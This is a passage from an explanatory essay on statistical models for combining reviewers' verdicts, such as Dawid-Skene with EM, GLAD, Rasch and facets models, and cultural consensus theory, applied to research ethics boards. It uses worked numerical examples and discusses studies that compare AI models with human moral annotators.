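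The calculation is easier to interpret as odds. Before the vote, the odds that the case is approvable are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Board 1 approves approvable cases 4.5 times as often as non-approvable ones (0.9 / 0.2), so its approval multiplies the odds by 4.5. Board 2's approval multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Board 3's rejection multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The odds end up at 6 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.857.

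Board 3's rejection is fairly weak evidence because the board also rejects many approvable cases. Its approval would be much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that the case is approvable by seven, because the board rarely approves a non-approvable case. If Board 3 had approved and Board 2 had rejected, the probability would have been 0.931, but a majority vote would have given the case the same label either way.

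With these tables, the more probable verdict always matches the majority, but this is not true in general. Suppose one board is right 95% of the time on both kinds of case, two others are right 60% of the time, and half of all cases are approvable. If the first board approves a case and the other two reject it, the probability that the case is approvable is 0.89. Weighting votes by the boards' accuracy can therefore favor a dissenting verdict over the majority's if the dissenting board has a good record.

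### Updating the tables

The example assumed that the error-rate tables were known, but in practice the researcher has to estimate them from the same votes. If the right verdicts were known, the researcher could fill in the tables by counting each board's mistakes. The researcher could also work out the probable right verdicts from known tables, as above. When neither is known, the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out both steps.

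The expectation step, or E-step, repeats the calculation above for every case. For case i and possible right verdict k, it gives the probability Tᵢₖ:

Tᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The sum below the line runs over all the possible right verdicts m, so that the probabilities for each case add up to 1.

The maximization step, or M-step, uses these probabilities as fractional counts. With N cases, it updates the shares and the tables:

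πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Tᵢₖ

θⱼ(k, v) = (sum of Tᵢₖ over the cases on which board j gave verdict v) / (sum of Tᵢₖ over all the cases that board j reviewed)

Five invented cases show how this works. The last column comes from the starting tables above.

| Case | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Probability that the case is approvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | Approve | Approve | 0.992 |
| B | Approve | Approve | Reject | 0.857 |
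| C | Approve | Reject | Approve | 0.931 |
| D | Reject | Approve | Reject | 0.143 |
| E | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0.018 |

Case B, worked by hand above, now counts as 0.857 of an approvable case and 0.143 of a non-approvable one. The probabilities in the last column add to 2.941, so the new share of approvable cases is 2.941 / 5, or 0.588. Board 3 approved cases A and C, which together count as 1.923 approvable cases, so its new rate of approving approvable cases is 1.923 / 2.941, or 0.654. The same two cases count as 0.077 of a non-approvable case, out of 2.059 in total, so the board's new rate of approving non-approvable cases is 0.077 / 2.059, or 0.037.

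| Board | Approves approvable cases: before | After | Approves non-approvable cases: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.2 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.677 | 0.3 | 0.489 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.654 | 0.1 | 0.037 |

Board 2's rates get worse in both columns because it was the lone dissenter on cases C and D, voting to reject one and approve the other. A second E-step with the new tables raises the probability for case B from 0.857 to 0.863. The algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Five cases are far too few for reliable estimates, but the arithmetic is the same for 5,000 cases.

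Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to obtain the estimates. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that a run may stop at a local maximum, below the highest possible value. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting from several different guesses and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. Walter and Irwig maximized the same kind of likelihood from starting values based on the majority's opinion and found that three rounds were usually enough.

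### Why three boards are the minimum

The votes can determine the error rates only if they contain at least as many independent pieces of information as there are unknown numbers. With two possible verdicts, each board adds two unknowns, its rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly approving. The share of approvable cases adds one more. Walter and Irwig compare this total with the number of possible vote patterns minus one, because the shares of cases with each pattern must add up to 1.

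| Boards | Unknown numbers | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Matching totals are necessary but don't guarantee a solution. Hanada and Futami explain why three boards are enough, as long as each is informative, meaning that it approves approvable and non-approvable cases at different rates. The tables from the worked example can illustrate their argument.

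Board 1 approves 62% of cases and Board 2 approves 60%. If their votes were unrelated, 37.2% of cases would be approved by both boards, but the share is 45.6%. Given conditional independence, the excess of 0.084 can only come from both boards responding to the right verdict. It equals π(1 − π)δ₁δ₂, where π is now the share of approvable cases and δ is a board's approval rate for approvable cases minus its rate for the rest. For Board 1, δ₁ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

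The excess is 0.1008 for Boards 1 and 3, and 0.072 for Boards 2 and 3. Multiplying the two figures that involve Board 1 and dividing by the third makes the other boards' gaps cancel out:

(0.084 × 0.1008) / 0.072 = 0.1176 = π(1 − π)δ₁²

Finding π requires one more quantity, a measure of how far all three boards depart together from their usual approval rates. Given its value in this example, π can only be 0.6 or 0.4. If π is 0.6, Board 1's gap is the square root of 0.1176 / 0.24, or 0.7. Its two approval rates must then be 0.9 and 0.2, since no other pair with that gap gives an overall rate of 62%. The other two boards' rates follow in the same way.

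The other value, 0.4, fits the votes equally well. In that solution the two classes are swapped, so 40% of cases are "approvable" and Board 1 approves 20% of them. Every pattern of votes has the same probability under both solutions, however many cases the boards review. Statisticians call this label switching.

Hanada and Futami prevent it with an orientation rule, for example that one designated annotator must say yes more often when the true answer is yes. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) instead starts EM from tables in which almost every verdict is right, which makes it likely to converge on the sensible solution. In its experiments, this start also fitted held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts. Both methods assume that the boards, or at least one of them, do better than chance. This is reasonable for ethics boards, but the votes can't confirm it, because boards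 that systematically approved bad studies and rejected good ones could produce the same votes.

Two boards can sometimes be enough to estimate error rates if both review the same two groups of cases. Hui and Walter used this design for medical tests in 1980. The six unknowns are each board's two error rates and the share of cases in each group that should be approved. The votes provide three free frequencies per group, or six in total. The shares must differ between the groups, but each board's error rates must be the same in both. That second condition could fail if the groups were drug trials and school surveys, because a board full of physicians might well do better on the trials.

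### Enough shared cases

These counts describe what we could learn from the boards' votes if the boards reviewed an unlimited number of cases together. Real boards usually share few cases or none. When twelve English boards reviewed the same transfusion trial, there were plenty of boards but only one case, which is too few to estimate how often any of them makes mistakes.

The three boards that Angell and colleagues compared had 18 applications in common. If the right verdict could be favourable, provisional or unfavourable, the model would have 20 unknowns by Walter and Irwig's formula. Three boards choosing among three verdicts can produce 27 combinations, so 18 applications would leave at least nine unobserved, even without counting the "outside remit" verdicts. A provisional opinion is also an odd choice for the right verdict because it only postpones the decision.

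Even a large dataset can leave some error rates uncertain. Walter and Irwig analysed the judgments of three experienced readers who looked for pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs, on the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. They used a model to estimate that 5.4% of the men, or about 91, had the condition and that the three readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. The standard errors of the miss rates, which measure how much the estimates could vary by chance, were between 11 and 17 percentage points. The false-alarm rates were much more precise, with standard errors of half a point or less, because nearly all the men did not have the condition.

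A majority vote would have found the condition in only 76 men and implied that the readers missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. It makes the readers look better because it counts a man as healthy when two of them miss his condition.

Ethics boards that review few studies unfit for approval would create a similar difficulty. Estimates of how often they wrongly approve such studies would be based on a handful of cases, and those are probably the mistakes that research participants would most want measured.

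### Priors and partial pooling

When data are sparse, EM often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible. For example, if a board happens to reject all five non-approvable cases it reviews, EM may estimate that it never approves such a case. A single approval from this board would then reduce the probability that a case is non-approvable to zero, whatever the other boards decided.

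A Bayesian version of the model avoids this by adding a prior, an assumption about which error rates are plausible, made before anyone sees the votes. The usual choice, a Dirichlet prior, works roughly like adding imaginary cases to each board's record. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds about eight cases for each possible right verdict and treats 60% of the board's verdicts on them as correct. With two possible verdicts, that is 4.8 correct verdicts and 3.2 mistakes.

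The board with five correct rejections now has an estimated rate of wrong approvals of 3.2 / (5 + 8), or about 25%, instead of 0%. If it had correctly rejected 100 such cases, the estimate would be 3.2 / 108, or about 3%. The imaginary cases affect the estimate a lot at first and much less as real cases accumulate. Pullin and colleagues treat the imaginary cases as an approximation, because the arithmetic would be exact only if the right verdicts were known.

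A fixed prior gives every board the same imaginary record, regardless of how the other boards perform. Partial pooling instead estimates the typical board from the data and uses it to steady the estimates for boards with few cases. Paun and colleagues introduced such a hierarchical version of the model in 2018. It gives board j a score γⱼ(k, v) for each entry in its table and draws the scores from a bell curve that all the boards share. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

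θⱼ(k, v) = exp(γⱼ(k, v)) / Σᵤ exp(γⱼ(k, u))

The sum runs over all the verdicts u the board could give. With two verdicts, scores of 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one give a probability of 0.88 that the board is right. Pullin and colleagues use 2 and 0 as the prior means of these scores.

The width of the bell curve shows how much boards differ. If they are similar, the model moves the estimates for a board with little data strongly towards the average. Estimates for a board with hundreds of cases change little. According to Pullin and colleagues, Paun's team found that this generally improved the predictions.

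For ethics labels, partial pooling will at first make a new board with an unusual but defensible standard look more typical than it is. As the board's record grows, its estimated error rates will move away from the average, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a decline in the quality of its reviews.

### Moral values in 100,000 texts

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a Bayesian version of the model to moral labels and used the results to compare AI models with people. Their annotators read short texts and marked which moral values each one expressed (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity). They did not judge whether anything was right or wrong. The five values come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of how people in different cultures reason about morality.

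The annotations came from three existing collections. The last two columns give the average number of annotations per text and how well the annotators agreed about the five values.

| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Annotations | Annotations per text | Agreement (PABAK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23, trained | 128,454 | 3.8 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6, trained | 61,226 | 3.4 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
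| News passages | 54,867 | 654, crowdsourced | 73,001 | 1.3 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

PABAK is an adjusted form of kappa that does not fall just because one answer is much more common than the other. For two possible answers, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. A value of 0.71 means annotators agreed about 86% of the time, and 0.33 means they agreed about 67% of the time.

Some earlier researchers reduced such annotations to single labels by taking the majority's answer, while others counted a value as present if even one annotator marked it. Skorski and Landowska's model considers who marked it and how reliable that person seems to be. For each yes-or-no question, its prior is like having already seen each annotator give two correct answers and half a wrong one, so it assumes only weakly that people are usually right.

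Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the same questions. The statistical model was then fitted to the human annotators plus one AI model at a time. Each fit gave an inferred truth for every text and an error-rate table for each annotator, human or AI.

They compared annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of an annotator's accuracy on "yes" texts and on "no" texts. The AI models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. When a value was present, the models missed it 19.4% of the time on average, against 52.7% for people. When a value was absent, the models reported it somewhat more often than people did, 16.1% of the time against 10.1%. But DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at only the 14th percentile when the question was whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

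The estimate that people miss 52.7% of the moral content in what they read depends on the inferred truth, which the AI model under test helped to determine. In the news collection, passages averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the AI model supplied more than 40% of all the answers. With so little overlap between people, the prior and the AI model's answers may have strongly influenced the comparison.

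The assumption that each text has one correct label also affects minority readings. Suppose most annotators mark a text only when it makes an explicit moral claim, while a few also mark it when the claim is only implied. Both seem defensible ways to decide whether a text "expresses" a value, but the model must treat one of the answers about each disputed text as a mistake.

Skorski and Landowska discuss several texts in which no human annotator had marked any moral content. In one, the writer asks whether Macron, the French president, should dispose of "the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little to support the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the text for care, fairness and authority, and Skorski and Landowska say the human annotators missed this content. They also asked an independent expert to check a selection of posts in which the AI models had found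 much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. This is some evidence that the models' readings are defensible, but one expert's agreement does not show that everyone who left those posts unmarked made a mistake.

The model gives probabilities rather than firm labels. A probability of 0.6 that a text expresses care means there is a 60% chance that "yes" is the one true answer, not that 60% of careful readers would say yes. The probabilities therefore don't measure inherent human disagreement, although Skorski and Landowska say that they capture it.

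The gap between the model's probabilities and the label distribution grows with the number of annotators. Suppose ten people, each right 70% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", split six to four in favour of "yes". If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.84. If fifty such people split thirty to twenty, it is 0.9998. A label distribution would give "no" 40% in both cases, but under the model "no" is almost certainly wrong in the second.

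### A board with a minority standard

The same thing can happen to an ethics board. Suppose three boards review 50 studies. All three approve the same 30 and reject the same 10. Boards 1 and 2 approve the remaining 10, which are emergency studies with delayed consent. Board 3 reads each of these carefully and rejects them all because, like the third board in the drip study, it insists on prior consent.

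The Dawid–Skene model without priors can reproduce these votes exactly. It estimates that 40 of the 50 studies are approvable, that Boards 1 and 2 never make mistakes, and that Board 3 wrongly rejects 10 of the 40, an error rate of 25%. It also estimates that each of the ten emergency studies is approvable with probability 1. The model would assign the same error rate to a board that had carelessly misread the consent plans in those ten studies.

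Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, place Dawid and Skene's approach among models that assume one truth for everyone and count an annotator's stable tendencies as error. Their example is a person who lacks medical knowledge and twice denies that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of broken bones. It is fair to call that an error, but although Board 3 is just as consistent, the other boards cannot point to a fact that contradicts its verdicts.

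In Walter and Irwig's X-ray study, Reader 2 had the highest error rates. Walter and Irwig said he might have been using different diagnostic strategies, despite attempts to give the readers a common definition. They also noted that the other two readers might share the same errors, which would make him look worse than he was.

A board's estimated error rate therefore depends partly on which other boards are in the dataset. Suppose Board 2 comes to share Board 3's view of consent and also rejects the ten emergency studies. The model now estimates that only 30 studies are approvable and that Board 1 wrongly approves 10 of the other 20. Board 1's estimated error rate on non-approvable studies rises from 0% to 50%, although Board 1 has not changed any of its verdicts.

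## Hard cases and ambiguous cases

*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes that error rates in Dawid and Skene's model vary with the right verdict but not with the difficulty of the case. If a board wrongly rejects 10% of approvable studies, the model gives each one a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, whether it is a questionnaire about breakfast or a gene therapy trial.

Hard cases make boards tend to err on the same cases. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and each of three boards is right on 99% of the easy cases and 61% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. If every case were equally hard, the majority would be wrong on about 10% of cases, but with this mixture it is wrong on about 17%. A model with no difficulty term would also underestimate how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, giving 1.5% when the true figure is 4.7%.

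### Ability and easiness

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a term for difficulty. They wanted to combine labels that strangers on the internet had given to images, and they called their model GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). It estimates the ability of each labeller, the difficulty of each image and the right label, all from the same votes. If boards take the place of labellers, the probability that a board gives the right verdict is:

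P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ab))

Here, a is the board's ability and b is the case's easiness, which is always positive. A board with an ability of 2 has a 95% chance of being right on a case with an easiness of 1.5, because ab is 3. If the easiness is only 0.1, ab is 0.2 and the chance falls to 55%.

| Board's ability (a) | Easy case (b = 1.5) | Hard case (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 55% |
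| 0.5 | 68% | 51% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 5% | 45% |

A board with an ability of 0 is guessing. A board with a negative ability can tell the two kinds of case apart but tends to give the opposite verdict, perhaps because it has misunderstood the instructions. The best board does far better than the second on the easy case but hardly better on the hard one. A mistake on an easy case therefore lowers a board's estimated ability much more than a mistake on a hard case does.

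The formula also gives a simple rule for combining votes. If approvable and non-approvable cases are equally common, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that a case is approvable are:

b × (total ability of the boards that approve − total ability of the boards that reject)

If a board with an ability of 2 approves and two boards with abilities of 1 and 0.5 reject, the approving side's total ability is higher by 0.5. The probability that the case is approvable is 68% if the easiness is 1.5 and 51% if it is 0.1. Once the abilities are known, difficulty changes the probability of each verdict but not which one is more probable.

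Whitehill and colleagues tested the difficulty term in a simulation with fifty labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, and everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. In a test with real people, twenty online workers marked which smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, meaning that a muscle around the eyes was active. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, against 72% for a majority vote.

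Each of these tests had a right answer that did not depend on the workers' opinions. The computer assigned the labels in the simulation, and a muscle is either active or not. The results are good evidence that a difficulty term helps when a right answer exists, but they don't show whether one exists for delayed consent.

GLAD also needs more reviewers per case than most ethics datasets have, because it must estimate the easiness of each case from only a handful of votes. Three boards of equal ability can only agree or split two to one, so the model could give their cases only two levels of difficulty. GLAD gives each board a single ability score, so unlike Dawid and Skene's tables, it cannot describe a board that often rejects good studies but rarely approves bad ones.

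*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. One of its models adjusts each reviewer's ability according to the right answer and adds a table of the wrong answers that reviewer tends to give. It could represent a board that is good at recognizing approvable studies, poor at recognizing the rest, and worse at both when the protocol is long.

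### Cases that fool most boards

Under GLAD, a board with positive ability always has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the case. But some cases mislead people. A protocol might state on its first page that participants can withdraw at any time, and on page 40 that surgeons cannot remove the implant. Most boards might wrongly approve this study.

An older family of models can describe such a case. Georg Rasch developed his model for school tests, and it uses the difference between ability and difficulty where GLAD uses a product:

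P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A board with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of being right on a case with a difficulty of −1 and a 12% chance on a case with a difficulty of 3.

A researcher who has only the boards' verdicts has no answer key to check them against. If 88% of equally able boards approve a study, it may be an easy case that deserves approval, or it may have a hidden flaw that only 12% noticed. The votes fit both explanations equally well. If the boards differ in ability and the abler ones tend to reject the study, a hidden flaw becomes more likely, but the researcher has to infer which boards are abler from the same votes.

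Label switching is a problem here too, because reversing every right verdict and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Wullschleger and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from the majority's labels, which in effect assumes that majorities are usually right. In tests on six collections of labels with known answers, the abilities and difficulties their models inferred without the answers closely tracked those inferred with them for most collections. Ethics boards have no such answers, so a study that nearly every reviewer misjudged would probably go into the dataset as an easy one.

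### Severity

GLAD has no term for severity. If one board approves a study and another rejects it only because that board applies stricter standards, the model can represent the disagreement only as a difference in ability or as chance.

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended Rasch's model to performances that judges have to score, such as essays and dives. In their model, the log-odds that a judge gives one rating rather than the rating just below it are the candidate's ability, minus the difficulty of the task, minus the severity of the judge, minus the height of that step on the scale. For boards that approve or reject protocols, a simple version is:

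log(P(approve) / P(reject)) = approvability − severity

A study with an approvability of 1 has a 73% chance of approval from a board with a severity of 0 and a 27% chance from a board with a severity of 2. The formula places studies on a scale from less to more approvable and gives each board its own threshold on that scale. It does not define a right verdict, so a severe board's extra rejections do not count as mistakes.

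Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on fifteen tasks. Despite thorough training, the judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51. A candidate with a 50% chance of getting the top rating rather than the second-highest from the strictest judge would have had a 70% chance with the most lenient. After adjusting for the judges' severity, the model's ability estimate was very slightly higher for a candidate who scored 25 points than for one who scored 33.

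In *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, Linacre (1998) objects to treating judges as interchangeable "scoring machines". He expects judges to share an understanding of the task but rate independently, so some disagreement is normal, and part of it comes from stable differences in leniency. He also warns that pressure to agree can make ratings look better than they are. Judges who know that a large disagreement will cause trouble avoid extreme ratings, and their agreement is then weak evidence about the performances. Boards could respond similarly if officials penalized inconsistency, since a provisional opinion is a safe choice for a board that does not want to stand out.

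A severe board can still misapply a binding rule, for instance by rejecting every payment above £30 when the rules allow £50. The model also cannot show which threshold is best. Analysts usually set the average board's severity at zero, so boards that are all far too lenient would look the same as boards that are all about right.

A single severity score also describes some boards poorly. The board that insists on prior consent rejected ten emergency studies and otherwise agreed with the other boards. Its score would be above average, and the model would wrongly predict that it is stricter about questionnaires too. A researcher could give each board a separate severity score for each type of study, but would need many more shared cases.

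Those shared cases are essential even for the simple model. If one board reviews all the drug trials and another reviews all the surveys, nobody can tell a severe board from one that received weak studies. Linacre and colleagues avoided this by rotating the judges so that each candidate was rated by a varying combination of three. Each judge gave 287 ratings on average, and the standard error of the severity estimates was about 0.09. Angell and colleagues' three boards shared 18 applications. With 18 yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error would be at least 0.47, more than half the gap between the strictest and most lenient histotechnology judges.

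### Four kinds of even split

If ten boards of equal ability review a study and five approve it, GLAD rates the study as extremely difficult. An even split is most likely when each board has a 50% chance of being right, so the easiness that best fits the vote is as close to zero as possible. But the boards may all have understood the study perfectly and disagreed about what is right.

The terminology in this field makes it easy to confuse ambiguity with difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues describe an image of infinite difficulty as "very ambiguous", and *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) uses the same phrase for tasks with a high GLAD difficulty. Chew and colleagues combine ambiguity and difficulty in a single term for each item. For ethics labels, it helps to separate four kinds of case that could all divide ten boards equally.

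A difficult case has a right verdict that reviewers are likely to miss. For example, a protocol might give the daily dose of a toxic drug per kilogram of body weight on page 12 and the safe daily maximum on page 60. Only a reviewer who multiplies the dose by body weight will notice that patients over 90 kilograms would receive too much.

An under-described case leaves out a fact that the verdict depends on. Suppose researchers want to interview prisoners, but the case description omits whether taking part will affect parole. Five boards assume it will and reject the study, while another five assume it won't and approve it. Adding that fact to the description might lead all ten to agree.

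In other cases the facts are complete but the rule is vague. If a study keeps tissue in a fridge overnight, boards may keep disagreeing about it until the regulator explains what counts as "storage".

The last kind of case is morally contested. Suppose researchers want to infect healthy adults with a disease to test a vaccine. They expect one volunteer in 5,000 to die, the volunteers understand this, and the rules leave the decision to the review board. Some boards hold that informed adults may accept such a risk to help other people, while others hold that doctors should never impose it on a healthy person. More time, facts or guidance might change a few minds but probably wouldn't end the disagreement.

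GLAD would assign all four studies the same difficulty. It handles contested cases especially poorly when a board dissents on principle. If GLAD uses the majority's labels for the ten emergency studies and assigns a positive ability to the board that insists on prior consent, it gives that board less than a 50% chance of rejecting each study. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then less than 1 in 1,000, although anyone who knew the board's view of consent could have predicted all ten.

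*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) includes a variant in which each item has a distribution of labels instead of a single correct one. Each worker draws a personal answer from that distribution, and GLAD's formula then determines whether the worker reports it correctly. This variant can represent contested cases, but an even split in the reported labels could still result from either divided opinions or reporting errors.

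### Asking reviewers about the case

A researcher can also ask the reviewers whether a case is ambiguous. Along with a verdict, each reviewer could say how clear-cut the case is, how confident they are in the verdict, and what share of other reviewers they think would give the same one.

The first question is about the case. A low answer should mean that a sensible person could defend another verdict, but reviewers may take "clear-cut" to mean "clear to me" unless the researcher explains the term. Alternatively, the researcher can let reviewers mark every verdict they consider acceptable. The second question is about the reviewer's state of mind. The third calls for a prediction about other people, and it is the only one of the three whose answer the researcher can check. If a reviewer expects 90% of colleagues to agree and only 40% do, the prediction was wrong, whether or not the verdict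 was sound.

The three boards that reviewed the drip study might answer like this:

| Board | How clear-cut is the case? | How confident are you? | How many other boards would agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the study | Not very | Fairly | 60% |
| Rejects it after skipping page 14 | Very | Very | 95% |
| Rejects it because it insists on prior consent | Not very | Very | 25% |

Both boards that rejected the study are confident, so confidence does not distinguish them. The careless board is confident because it doesn't know it missed something, and the third board is confident because it has thought about consent for years. The third board also knows that many sensible people disagree with it, so it can be sure of its verdict without thinking the case is clear-cut. Conversely, a new member may see that a study of routine blood tests is straightforward but doubt whether she has understood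 the form.

The predictions separate the two rejections better. The third board expects to be in a minority, presumably because it knows the case for delayed consent and has rejected it. The board that skipped page 14 expects nearly everyone to agree and will be surprised when others approve. Surprise is therefore a good reason to check a board's decision for mistakes first, but it is weak evidence on its own. Members with strong views about consent may wrongly assume everybody shares them, and a careless board may expect to be outvoted because it usually is.

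Ratings of how clear a case is are also a poor way to detect difficult cases. A reviewer who never compared the dose on page 12 of a protocol with the limit on page 60 will probably call the study clear-cut. Reviewers are more likely to rate a case as unclear when a fact is missing, a rule is vague or values conflict. Asking them which of these applied would take little time. If a reviewer answers, "I don't know whether this affects parole," the researcher can add that information to the case description.

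### Ambiguity by design

Researchers can also decide in advance which cases are ambiguous. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* for MoralChoice, an early test of language models' moral choices. Each scenario offers two actions. In one of the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road can either wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In one of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

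Scherrer and colleagues built the two sets differently. For the low-ambiguity set, they had GPT-4 write 1,142 scenarios, each with one good action and one that broke a moral rule such as "do not kill". They removed duplicates, then had three annotators judge whether one action in each scenario was clearly preferable, and kept the scenarios where a majority said it was. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, each with two unattractive actions, and had another model produce 2,000 more in the same style. They removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios themselves, but do not describe having annotators check whether the remaining scenarios were ambiguous.

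"High ambiguity" in MoralChoice therefore describes what the researchers intended, while "low ambiguity" describes what at least two of three annotators thought. Some low-ambiguity scenarios are less obvious than the pedestrian one. In one, a basketball player must decide whether to exaggerate a fall to win a free throw. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred exaggerating it. The dataset labels this the worse action, but many players might consider it part of the game.

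Most of the models were uncertain in the high-ambiguity scenarios, as Scherrer and colleagues expected, but some had clear preferences. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 all strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues guessed that training on human preferences had caused this. These models are now old, but the result is a useful example of confidence about a contested case. The dataset has no right answer for that scenario, so the result does not show that the models were wrong.

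Researchers still use MoralChoice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) combines all 1,367 of its scenarios to measure how often two AI agents choose the same action. (Scherrer and colleagues give the total as 1,767 at one point, but their two sets add up to 1,367.) In one of MoralChoice's low-ambiguity scenarios, a surgeon must choose between following procedures and making a critical mistake. Ethics boards seldom face such a choice. A dataset made of such extremes reveals little about the many cases in between.

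### Certain about divided cases

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured controversy and confidence separately in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They took 135 dilemmas, with 54,827 verdicts in total, from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide whether they were at fault. They defined controversy as the share of verdicts on the less popular side, and deliberately chose many divided cases. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the less popular side received at least 30% of the verdicts.

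A language model estimated how certain each side was by rating the comment that accompanied each verdict on a four-point scale of certainty. Only the top rating counted as certain. The majority was usually more certain when the minority was small, but either side could be more certain when the forum was almost evenly divided.

The experiment's 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence, also on a four-point scale. Some then saw how the forum had divided, some saw how certain each side was, and some saw both. A control group saw neither and chose a topic label for the dilemma instead. Everyone then judged the dilemma and rated their confidence again.

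A judgment was "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and "strengthened" if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose. Only 1,924 of the 4,318 judgments could be strengthened, because the rest had started at the top of the confidence scale.

| What participants saw | Weakened, of all judgments | Strengthened, of those with room to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
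| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the forum had divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The starting ratings are the best evidence here that people can be confident about ambiguous cases. Participants were as confident as the scale allowed in 2,394 of their first judgments (55%), although most of the dilemmas had divided the forum. Each participant received dilemmas at random, so about 78% of the judgments must have concerned the 105 divided ones. Even if everyone had been certain about the other 30 dilemmas, participants would still have been certain in about 43% of their judgments on the divided ones. A researcher who relied on low confidence to find the ambiguous cases would have missed many of them.

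Participants' judgments shifted after they saw only numbers, with no new facts or arguments. Among those who saw only how the forum had split, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the participant was in the majority. Reviewers should therefore record their ratings before they learn how others voted. Otherwise, a low confidence rating may mean only that the reviewer has just learned she is in the minority.

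Chen and colleagues do not claim that the revised judgments were better. They point out that support from confident allies might help a minority keep a sound view under pressure, but might also help it keep a mistaken one. Their participants were members of the public judging family quarrels and similar conflicts, mostly in English. Professionals who review protocols every month may respond differently to a vote.

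It is unclear whether any study of ethics boards has collected ratings of ambiguity, confidence or expected agreement. A board could collect them fairly easily by asking each member to write down a verdict and the three ratings before the meeting begins. It should keep the individual answers, because an average can hide disagreement. A board may report that it is undecided when all its members are unsure about a study, but also when nine are certain that the study should go ahead and nine are certain that it should not.

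## Models that allow more than one right verdict

Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD both assume that each case has one right verdict. If careful boards hold two views of delayed consent, these models must treat one view as a mistake. Anthropologists have a similar problem when people in the same town disagree about which diseases are contagious, and in the 1980s they developed a way to check whether a group of people shares one set of answers.

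### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist studying an unfamiliar community doesn't know the right answers to her questions, or which of the people she interviews know the most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* how to estimate both from the interviews alone. In their method, cultural consensus theory, the right answer to a question is the one that members of the culture share. If the people of a town class arthritis as contagious, that is the right answer about the town's beliefs, even if a doctor would disagree.

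Applied to ethics boards, the theory defines the right verdict as the one a group of boards shares, and an error as a departure from that verdict. A group's shared verdicts could still all be morally wrong.

The theory makes three assumptions. One set of right answers applies to everybody. People's answers are conditionally independent, as in Dawid and Skene's model. And all the questions are equally hard, so each person has a single competence, D, the probability of knowing an answer rather than guessing it. If there are L possible answers and people guess without favouring any of them:

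P(right) = D + (1 − D) / L

A board with a competence of 0.6 that must approve or reject would be right 80% of the time, because it knows 60% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly.

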